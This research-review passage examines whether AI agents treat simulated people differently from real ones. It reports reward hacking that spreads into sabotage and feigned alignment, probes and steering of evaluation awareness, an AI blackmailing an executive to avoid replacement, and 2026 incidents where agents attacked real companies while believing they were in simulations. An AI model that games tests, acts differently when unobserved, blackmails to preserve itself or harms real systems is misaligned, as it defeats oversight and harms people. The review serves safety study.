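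De Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one and then applying the old goal. He tests this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four squares until it learns there are five. His program searches for the translation that makes the two models' predictions of movements and sensor readings match as closely as possible. The best translation it found matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

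Something similar could happen to an agent trained in a simulation that has the goal of keeping people's health counters from falling. Suppose it learns about the computer that ran the simulation and the world outside. In its new model, "people" could refer to either data in that computer or the human beings outside it. De Blanc's method matches things by what the agent senses and what its actions do. Once the agent's sensors are in a real warehouse, the workers are a better match than the data, so its goal would then apply to them.

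Harm would be more difficult to translate than the concept of a person. The simulated counter in the earlier example was a poor guide to real injuries, so no translation of it would be accurate, although a translation of "person" might be. De Blanc also calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models, so it is far from handling either concept in practice.

An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal concerns only its own inputs, because it will have inputs whatever it believes about their source. The warehouse controller may have such a goal, for example keeping certain laser patterns at a distance. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory in general because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may seek to manipulate that signal.

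### Cheating in coding exercises

Developers often train language models on coding exercises, where a program runs tests on the model's answers and rewards it for passing. Solving the problem is usually the best way to pass, but a model may also learn to pass by, for example, ending the program before the tests run. Getting the reward without doing the task is called reward hacking. It differs from goal misgeneralisation because the fault is in the reward itself, and the cheating agent scores well.

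In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used coding environments from Anthropic's own model training and told the models about possible hacks through a prompt or documents written for the purpose. The models learned to cheat, then misbehaved in tests unrelated to cheating on code: they pretended to share their trainers' aims, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

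The Anthropic researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has since begun to use the method in training its Claude models.

Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the cheating models' misconduct in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks. The training may have shown the difference between good and bad conduct only in conversations, much as the first CoinRun levels never showed the difference between reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall.

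### Replications in 2026

Two groups have tried to reproduce these results with models that anyone can download. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time and had become more misaligned on an average of ten measures. Adding a prompt that described reward hacking as aligned behaviour kept their misalignment scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

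In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute studied four models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. They found plenty of reward hacking, but it spread much less consistently to other kinds of misbehaviour. In one test, the model plays a trading assistant whose program will expand if another human manager breaks the rules, and it has a chance to fabricate evidence of a violation. One version of Olmo-7B framed the manager in 65 per cent of runs but misbehaved in at most 5.5 per cent of runs on each of the other three tests.

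Inoculation prompts didn't clearly help either. In one comparison, models trained with permission to cheat showed the most misconduct on two of the tests. In reply to a reader, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much from this. Another follow-up, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that models trained only with RL learned to reward hack but did not become egregiously misaligned. However, *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that reward hacking itself carried over robustly to kinds of task not included in training.

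So the spread occurs in some models but is weak or absent in others. Golechha's group suggests that the difference may depend on how strongly a model already associates cheating with bad character, and on whether it has a firm self-image that cheating could change.

These experiments also mostly test transfer from one simulation to another. The manager in the trading test, for example, exists only in the text of the exercise. A model that frames him might or might not do the same to a real colleague.

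### Whether understanding makes the difference

The natural explanation for inoculation prompting is that what a model learns from an act depends on how it interprets the act. A child who learns to bluff in a card game doesn't usually become a liar, because bluffing is part of the game. Similarly, even if the act and the reward are the same, a model that cheats with permission may learn only how to pass the tests, while one that cheats against its developers' wishes may learn to act against those wishes in general.

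A result from the UK group fits this explanation. In some runs, they penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. With a high penalty, models tended to write reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem, and then cheated anyway. Misconduct spread more when there was no penalty and the models reasoned openly about the hack. The researchers suspect that the models that cheated without mentioning the hack had memorised it, but they base this on few runs.

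The two larger follow-ups make the explanation harder to accept as it stands. Jose and Stastny tried to give a model the relevant belief in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented articles and other documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacked answers. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without this preparation. Misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 for the prepared models and 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

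The same technique worked for a different belief. After training on documents in which reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to hack gave more answers that judged actions this way. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that the model learned from ordinary text. They tested one model in one environment, and more documents might have worked better. Even so, the model's statements about an act poorly predicted what it learned from performing it.

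Dubiński and colleagues raise the different problem that the permission can become a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on a set of answers that included 90 in the character of Adolf Hitler, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the models rarely or never said they were Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. Many also did when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but shares most of the words. If the models had learned the persona simply as part of a requested role play, the second instruction should have prevented it.

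A simpler account is that these models learned to behave in a certain way whenever the prompt looked a certain way. But the results varied a lot between training runs, and a different instruction produced a model that behaved this way only when given closely similar prompts. These experiments also trained models to copy prepared answers, whereas the Anthropic models learned by trial and error from their own attempts and reasoned before they answered. Both differences seem to matter. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own output to give false answers to trivia questions, the original prompt later triggered misconduct in 11.6 per cent of answers, compared with 21.6 per cent when it learned from another model's output. In the first case, a prompt with the opposite meaning triggered none. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the triggered rate was 3.1 per cent when the training data included the reasoning behind each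 answer and 6.3 per cent when the researchers removed it.

The experiments show that the description a model receives during training can change what transfers. They are weaker evidence that this happens because the model understands the description. The best evidence for understanding is probably the improvement from including reasoning about why the false answer is appropriate. The triggers with opposite meanings are the best evidence against it.

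None of these experiments varied, during training, whether the model thought the people affected were real. Suppose developers train a model in a simulated office that rewards speed and lets it overcharge clients without penalty. They could tell it that the clients are programs and nobody loses any money. If what the model learns depends on understanding that nobody is harmed, this might stop it from learning to be careless with real clients. If the model only learns to associate the wording with overcharging, it will overcharge whenever a message resembles the one from training. A manager who writes "these clients are not programs, and they can lose money" might then trigger the overcharging they meant to prevent. Under either explanation, a model that mistook real clients for simulated ones could still overcharge them.

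### Values from a simulated society

Developers can also use simulated people to teach good conduct directly. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions* (2023), Liu and colleagues set up a society of agents run by language models. Each agent answered a question, received comments and ratings from other agents, and revised its answer. The researchers then trained a model on records of these exchanges and reported that it did better than existing methods on alignment benchmarks and in human evaluations.

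The human evaluations test the result outside the simulated society. But both they and the benchmarks mainly measure what a model says, and Jose and Stastny's model also said what its trainers hoped for. Later work gives some reason for caution about inferring real conduct from simulated approval. In the study by Suh and colleagues, an assistant trained with a role-playing simulated user improved greatly with that user but hardly at all with people. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 OpenAI study in which training on documents about alignment raised a model's scores in situations like those in the documents, but the gains disappeared in more realistic ones.

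The simulated neighbours' standard for a considerate answer comes from human writing, so a model that learns to please them is learning human values indirectly, along with any errors the neighbours add.

### Raising agents in a sealed world

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes a more ambitious use of simulated societies, in which developers would test the character of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) before building it for use in the real world. Cannell expects such AI to resemble the brain. Agents would grow up together in a closed simulation, where they would learn, cooperate and compete. They would never find out that their world was simulated, and they would probably not learn the concepts they would need to wonder about it.

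Human judges would watch from outside and score how well each agent served the others' interests. The agents would not receive the scores, so they couldn't learn to behave well to please the judges. In the final tests, one agent might win enough power to choose between two endings. It could give its life to revive and empower all the others, or rule the world forever without them. Cannell also suggests letting the losers choose which winner's world they would like to live in.

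One objection is that the simulation contains no real humans. An agent that dies for its simulated neighbours has shown concern for them, but by the argument from Bayes' rule, this is equally good evidence for a goal that includes real humans and for one that leaves them out.

Cannell answers that developers would be looking for a design, and the agents in the simulation are only samples of it. He wants a design whose agents learn the values of those around them and then either act on those values or try to increase the others' power to get what they want. The real-world system would develop surrounded by human language and culture and would learn about people from people, so it would not have to carry over a concept of a person from the simulation.

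This reply makes good use of content externalism. If an agent's concept of a person depends on whom it grew up with, that is a problem for a robot that moves from a simulator to a warehouse, but it gives an agent raised among humans from the start a concept of humans. Even a design that produced concern only for "the sort of beings I grew up with" would lead such an agent to care about us.

Two designs can then be as hard to tell apart as the goals were. Suppose one design produces agents that care about others in any circumstances, and another produces agents that care about others only until it occurs to them that those others might be simulated. Both would pass every test in a world whose inhabitants can't form that thought. An agent raised on human culture would meet the idea early, in films, philosophy and perhaps Cannell's essay, so the first test that could distinguish the two designs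 would take place in the real world.

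## Studies of whether models tell the simulated from the real

A system can treat simulated people differently from real ones only if something inside it differs between the two cases. Researchers have looked for such differences in language models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. They have also compared how models behave when a situation seems real and when it seems artificial.

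### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations to test what information they carry. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that one layer of the model produces just two numbers for each prompt. (Real layers produce thousands.)

1. They average the activations for each group of prompts. Say the tests average (4, 3) and the ordinary prompts (1, −1).
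2. They subtract one average from the other, which gives (3, 4), and scale the result to length 1. The probe's direction is then (0.6, 0.8).
3. They score a new prompt by how far its activations point in that direction. A prompt with activations (2, 2) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8.
4. They compare the score with a threshold. The average test scores 4.8 and the average ordinary prompt −0.2, so they might choose the midpoint, 2.3. The probe then labels the new prompt a test.

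Researchers check the probe on prompts that weren't used to build it. They usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A high AUROC doesn't show that the model uses the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats that as a separate claim that requires an intervention. In steering, one such intervention, researchers add the direction to the activations or subtract it while the model runs. Subtracting twice the direction from (2, 2) leaves (0.8, 0.4), which scores 0.8 and falls on the ordinary side of the threshold. If the model's behaviour also changes, and a random direction of the same size has no such effect, the direction probably influences behaviour.

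### A board and a map

The best-known studies asked whether a model trained only on sequences represents what the sequences describe. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello with legal moves. Its training data contained no boards. The researchers trained probes to read the state of each of the 64 squares (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, did this accurately, but linear probes did poorly. When the researchers changed the activations to match a different board, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly.

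A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) revised part of this account. It relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, and linear probes then worked well. Earlier linear probes had failed because they looked for black and white discs. Black switches between "mine" and "yours" each turn, so no single direction could represent it throughout a game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that later work found linear representations of the board even in one-layer networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the tests to larger families of models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and presents its results as more direct evidence that models can learn the board from moves.

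Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for maps and timelines in the Llama-2 models in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave a model the name of a place, for example, and recorded its activations at the end of the name. They then looked for weights *W* that would turn the activations *A* into the correct coordinates *Y*, by minimising

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted coordinates. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to memorise the names it was fitted to. The method for dates is the same, with times replacing coordinates. *More than Correlation* (2023) applied linear probes to two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and plotted the predicted positions of large cities in four countries on a world map. Probes that predicted the distances between places also had low error, which suggests that the activations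 reflect the map's geometry as well as individual coordinates.

These studies show that a model's internal states can mirror a board or a map, but not which board or map the states are about. Othello-GPT's internal board fits a game with wooden discs, a game on a website, and a game that a program generated and nobody played. The interventions show that the network uses this internal board, but they can't distinguish the three games, because all three have the same legal moves. Newman's objection that shared structure alone can't determine what a representation is about therefore still applies. Similarly, Gurnee and Tegmark's probes predict the latitude of Paris, but Paris in an accurate simulation of Earth would have the same latitude.

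### Fiction, simulations and tests

Language models can easily separate well-known real things from well-known fictional ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) asked a model whether named minerals, rivers, companies and other things were real or fictional, and measured the probability it assigned to each answer. On average, the model assigned a 99.4 per cent probability of being real to the real things and 0.2 per cent to the fictional ones. The test used things described in the model's training data. An agent in a simulated office has a harder task, because it has to classify its own situation, and its training data probably didn't mention the customers.

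Most research on how models judge their own situation concerns evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested rather than put to real use. This differs from recognising a simulation, since a test can take place on real computers, and a company might run a simulation for planning without testing anybody.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute measured whether a model thinks its surroundings are simulated separately from whether it thinks somebody is examining its conduct, because the two beliefs could distort results in opposite directions. The first may make a model behave worse than it would in the real world, while the second may make it behave better. *Trilemma* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It counts an agent as aware of a simulation if, for example, the agent notices that the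 clock moves only when it uses a tool, but never treats the situation as a test.

"Real" can also mean more than one thing in such experiments. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model trained to add a marker to its output during evaluations. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, while telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also evaluate a deployed model.

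### What the probes detect

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built 480 probes to detect whether a prompt given to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was a test, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829. The probe that worked best across other collections of prompts had 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for a classifier that used only the prompt's length. That probe labelled between 37 and 100 per cent of the prompts in each of four sets of safety tests as tests.

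Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes that had an AUROC above 0.7 in all six open models they studied. They built each probe from pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses did not mention being tested. The probe's score for a prompt was a poor predictor of whether the response would mention a test, as the rank correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

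These results might only show that models recognise the style of a test. Benchmark questions often have four lettered options, and people rarely write to a chatbot that way. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from purpose by rewriting real users' messages as benchmark questions and by including casual conversation from a test set. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that two probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled as tests.

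| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual conversation from a test set | 0% | 100% |
| Users' ordinary messages | 0% | 0% |

The usual probe had learned to detect the format. The second probe did much better, so the activations contain something besides format that separates the two groups. But this may not be the purpose of the prompt. All the casual test prompts were opening lines from one collection of dialogues, so the probe could have learned to detect that collection.

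Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that probe scores can depend more on the wording of the prompts used to build the probe than on the model. The study put identical tasks inside 36 combinations of phrases announcing a test or ordinary use, and built a probe from each. Among four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, the correlation between a model's size and its probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the phrases. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variation in scores. Noël criticises the method but doesn't conclude that models fail to represent being tested.

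Other evidence suggests that some of the signal survives changes in wording. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reworded a set of questions so that Gemma 2 9B's accuracy in telling tests from deployment fell from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent. A probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98, so the information was still present in the model even though its answers no longer reflected it.

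These studies best support the conclusion that many models have internal states that differ between typical tests and typical conversations. It is less certain whether any of these states amounts to a concept of being tested, and a model with that concept might still lack a concept of the simulated.

### What steering changes

When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards the test side of their probes' directions, the models more often mentioned being tested, even though the same probes had predicted such remarks poorly. Such a direction may therefore also affect what a model will do.

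Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers. Steering towards "deployment" lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards "evaluation" raised it by the same amount. Steering in random directions had no effect.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found the opposite in QwQ-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They identified the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences where the model said it was being tested and the rest of its reasoning, then fixed those neurons at the level usual for the rest of its reasoning. With 5,000 neurons fixed, remarks about being tested almost disappeared. As they fixed more neurons, the model also refused fewer harmful requests.

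Feng and colleagues checked in two ways whether the model refused less simply because it no longer thought anyone was testing it. First, they looked only at questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons still reduced refusals from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent, so the loss of remarks about testing couldn't explain the whole drop. (Fixing the same number of random neurons gave 54.5 per cent.) Second, they repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that pushes the model towards refusing. This restored about half of the lost refusals. The neurons therefore seem to affect refusal directly, as well as affecting whether the model thinks it is being tested, and much of the drop came from disrupting that direct effect.

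These results may conflict because the models differ or because the researchers obtained their directions differently. A direction derived from test-like prompts might partly represent "this is hypothetical", which could make a harmful request seem less serious. Neurons identified from a model's own remarks about tests might instead partly represent suspicion of the request.

A steering direction can also work for reasons that have little to do with its label. Nguyen and colleagues told their model to answer questions badly, then tried to restore its accuracy by steering. Their probe directions recovered less than 5 per cent of the lost accuracy, but a feature associated with Japanese emoticons recovered more than 20 per cent. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20b with features for sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please)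 increased evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features for scheming.

Developers have used similar methods before releasing models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model, covers evaluation awareness in its alignment assessment. In a result quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's representations of being evaluated made it modestly more likely to go along with harmful instructions and misuse, with limited effects on other tests. Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model may behave worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, or asking "is this a test?" may be one of the ways it spots misuse, in which case it would ask the same question with real users. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card for that later model underestimates evaluation awareness,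 partly because written reasoning can leave out what the model has noticed.

### One representation of harm or two

Suppose a model can recognise that an action harms a customer and that the customer is simulated. It could have a single representation of harm that is active in both real and simulated settings, plus a separate marker for "not real", or it could have separate representations of real and simulated harm.

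This could affect what training in a simulated office teaches. If the model uses the same representation for simulated and real harm, training it to avoid harming simulated customers should carry over to real ones, unless it also learns to check the marker. If it uses separate representations, the training may leave its response to real harm largely unchanged.

The available findings slightly favour a single representation for both the simulated and the real, but none tests this directly. *The Pain Axis* (2026) studied a representation of harm in 25 models and found that it still distinguished harm to the model from another speaker's suffering when the scenes were dialogue in a book. The same representation therefore seems to work inside and outside fiction. However, the harm was to the model itself, such as threats of shutdown, and the fictional setting was a book rather than a simulated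 office.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction could make a model interpret it as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal directly. A model can therefore recognise harm without responding to it in the usual way, as the marker hypothesis requires. Feng and colleagues come closest to studying such a marker, since they partly separated recognition of a test from refusal. But they did not examine harm, so a model that refused less after their intervention may have recognised harm just as well as before.

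Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would distinguish the two hypotheses. It would need four versions of each of many stories. In one story, an agent sends a client the wrong invoice, and the client either loses money or notices in time. The client is either a real person or a program. Let *a* stand for the model's average activations in each version. If there is one representation of harm and a separate marker, and their effects simply add together, then

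*a*(real, loss) − *a*(real, no loss) = *a*(simulated, loss) − *a*(simulated, no loss)

The marker is present in both simulated versions, so subtracting one from the other removes it. If the model has two representations, the difference between the simulated versions should point in a different direction from the difference between the real ones. Researchers could then intervene on these directions.

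| Step | One representation and a marker | Two representations |
|---|---|---|
| Use a probe for real harm on simulated cases | Works about as well | Works poorly |
| Remove the direction for real harm | The model stops recognising harm in both settings | The model still recognises simulated harm |
| Remove only the "not real" marker | The model still recognises the harm, and may treat it as real | The representation of simulated harm stays in place |

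The result would probably be less clear-cut than the table, because two directions can partly overlap. Researchers would therefore need to know how much two estimates of the same direction differ, which they could measure by splitting the real cases in half and comparing the direction from each half. Noël's results suggest that they should also announce the simulation in many different ways, and Devbunova's results suggest that real and simulated cases should have the same format. Otherwise, the apparent marker might only reflect the word "simulated".

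The experiment might also reveal no representation of harm in the simulated cases. That would be some evidence that the model's concept of harm excludes purely simulated losses, as would an agent's retraction after learning that its customer was a program. A representation shared by simulated and real cases would be harder to interpret. It might be about harm in both settings, or only about real harm, with simulated cases activating it much as a sad film makes a viewer sad.

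### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025) placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, with no real people involved. In the main scenario, the model manages a company's email and learns that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to replace the model that afternoon. The researchers closed off other options so that blackmail seemed the only way for the model to protect itself or its assigned goal. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of runs.

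In another experiment, the researchers told Claude to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested.

The researchers gave the model the same scenario in every run and grouped the runs by whether it wrote that the situation was real or a test. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail.

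An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the model reasons carefully in 50 runs and hastily in another 50. Whatever it believes about the situation, it never resorts to blackmail in the careful runs and does so in 60 per cent of the hasty ones. Careful reasoning also makes it more likely to notice that the story is contrived, so it calls the situation a test in 45 of the careful runs but only 5 of the hasty ones.

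| What the model says | Careful runs | Hasty runs | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a test" | 45 | 5 | 3 of 50 (6%) |
| "This is real" | 5 | 45 | 27 of 50 (54%) |

These rates are close to the ones Anthropic found, although in the example the model's belief has no effect on what it does. A model that is already inclined to blackmail Kyle could also be less likely to say that the scenario is a test. Anthropic's result is compatible with a large effect of belief, a small one or none.

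Claude blackmailed Kyle less often in the runs it called tests. If its belief caused the difference, this is surprising, because a model that cared only about real people would have less reason to spare Kyle when it thought he was fictional. Claude may have seen the test as an examination of its own conduct, and so may have cared less about the harm to Kyle than about how the blackmail would look. To rule this out, another experiment would have to tell the model that Kyle was simulated without suggesting that anybody was judging it.

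Anthropic's follow-up report describes four more kinds of misconduct, including covert changes to code and help with fraud. These also occurred in simulations, so they still don't allow a comparison with real conduct.

The same problem of interpretation affects *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others. The grouping again depended on the model's own reasoning. In one episode, it considered that the right response in a simulated test might be to refuse a hazardous pouring task, but then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and did so. The models in this study rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, even though the camera images didn't look like photographs.

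### Varying realism by design

Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling how real each case seems. Nayan and colleagues gave a version of DeepSeek-R1 2,587 pairs of requests, with each pair describing the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. The model refused outright in 16.5 per cent of the real cases and 10.7 per cent of the hypothetical ones, but it complied about equally often, in 11.2 and 11.4 per cent of cases. The hypothetical wording mostly led the model to give ambiguous replies instead of outright refusals.

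They also gave 35 models harmful requests in several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of requests in their original wording, 12.2 per cent when the prompt said the situation was real, and 13.2 per cent when it said that a grader would assess the answer. The two statements therefore had nearly the same effect, perhaps because both made the models more cautious by suggesting that the answer mattered. Individual models varied a lot, and calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 percentage points.

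All these experiments change what the prompt says about the situation, but researchers can also make the situation itself more convincing. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), a study of agents responsible for people in a simulated habitat, corrected flaws in its simulation, and the agents then stopped calling the habitat a simulation in their reports. But in the reasoning that the researchers could record, Grok 4.7 referred to a simulation in 54 of 72 episodes, compared with 6 of 84 for its predecessor, Grok 4.6. The study found no sign that mentioning the simulation made an agent behave more safely.

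*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between models suspecting a test because of the environment, such as a tool that behaves oddly, and because of the task, such as an unusually convenient chance to do harm. The institute used records of its own staff's work with Claude Code, a coding agent, to recreate ordinary tasks. If a model suspects a test during one of these tasks, the environment is probably the cause. Better simulation can reduce that kind of suspicion, but a model might find a high-stakes task suspicious even in real use.

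Other methods start from real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes some that replay records of real work and add a test at the end, and its own method runs the model inside the software it would use after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) has a model continue real conversations with identifying details removed. GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness at most 2.6 times as often in these simulations as in actual use, and much more often in traditional evaluations. This makes the simulations better predictors of ordinary behavior. It also means that when a model doesn't object to a simulation, this is weak evidence that its concepts cover simulated people, since it may not have noticed that the people were simulated.

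A model may not settle on one view of whether its environment is simulated. In the UK institute's study of Mythos 5 and other models, most models considered in a majority of their runs whether internet services were simulated, and often said at different points in the same run that the services were real and that they were simulated. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did the same with individual targets, and leaves open how this affected its behaviour. This makes it harder to compare "real" and "simulated" runs, since a single run can belong to both groups. A better comparison would record what the model said about a target just before acting on it. Such statements also matter for the real intrusions of 2026, in which agents mistook live systems for simulated ones.

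## Incident reports: agents that took real systems for simulated ones

In most experiments on realism, the people at risk are simulated, whether or not the model treats them as real. In several security tests in 2026, however, agents attacked real organisations, in some cases while writing that everything around them was a simulation.

### The misconfigured exercises

The first public account was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. Each incident occurred during a capture-the-flag exercise, where a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve secret information. The prompts stated that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines had a live connection because Anthropic and Irregular, its evaluation partner, had misunderstood each other. The prompts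 also set no limits on where to look, and the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in released products.

Anthropic found three cases by searching 141,006 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. In August, while collecting transcripts for the independent evaluation organisation METR, it realised that the search had missed some transcripts, which included a fourth case from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found the same four cases but no others as serious. Anthropic published its assessment of the cases on 9 September.

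- Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company whose name was nearly identical to a real one's. It got into the real company's systems in four separate runs, and in the run that Anthropic studied most closely it deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
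- An internal research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut the machine down. While looking for it, the model broke into an unrelated organisation's system.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the software prevented this, and so did seven later attempts. It eventually broke into an outsider's machine and read someone's personal information.

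### What "PyPI" referred to

There are three possible explanations for what Mythos 5 did. Its word "PyPI" may have referred to a simulated library, as would be expected if concepts learned in simulation refer to simulated things. The word may instead have referred to the real library, and the model falsely believed it had reached an imitation. Or the model may have recognised that the library was real and published the package anyway.

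The model's own words count against the first diagnosis. Early in the run, it wrote that if this was the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack, which was "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was probably simulated. The model distinguished the real PyPI from a copy and objected only to attacking the real one. It could hardly have done this if its word "PyPI" covered only simulated libraries.

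Later, the model described what it was using as the simulation's own package index. The exercise had no such index, and the model's commands went to the real one. The model was mistaken about the real index, just as a driver who takes a real police officer for a cardboard one and says "that piece of cardboard" is mistaken about the officer.

A defender of the first diagnosis could reply that the model has two uses of the word, much as "Napoleon" could name both an emperor and an aardvark. On this view, the model learned one use from text and the other from practice with imitation websites, and it switched to the second once it had decided that it was in a simulation. The transcript doesn't rule this out. But the switch would then depend on the model's false judgement that it was in a simulation, so the second use of the word would add little to the explanation.

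Opus 4.7 did misapply a name. The prompt introduced it as the name of an invented company, and the model used it for a real company with almost the same name. This resembles Kripke's example of a speaker who mistakes one man raking leaves for another and calls him by the other man's name. The first diagnosis still doesn't fit, because the model applied a name from a fiction to something real, and it knew that the company was real.

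### The date as a clue

Mythos 5 gave two main reasons for thinking that the internet was simulated. It didn't recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for a website's identity), although they were genuine. And the systems it reached showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them.

The second reason is that a language model's training text ends some time before people use the model, so a model that assumes no time has passed since then will find later dates suspicious. In one of Anthropic's later stress tests, a model made this mistake when it argued that on the real internet the certificates would carry dates from 2025, because that was the year "in reality".

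The internal research model used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether its internet was real, and also ran tests. At one point it wrote, "What if the whole eval runs in a FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA". It concluded that the internet was a replica. Some of the evidence supported this, since a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. But when Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to another copy of the model, the copy interpreted 66 per cent of the pieces as signs of the real internet, compared with only 31 per cent for the model during the run.

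Much later, the model saw the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. The model thereby took back its claim that the hosts belonged to the exercise, which is close to the retraction that would favour the view that its concepts refer to real things. The second diagnosis therefore fits most of this run, since the model had a false belief about real machines and then corrected it.

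### Replaying the decisions

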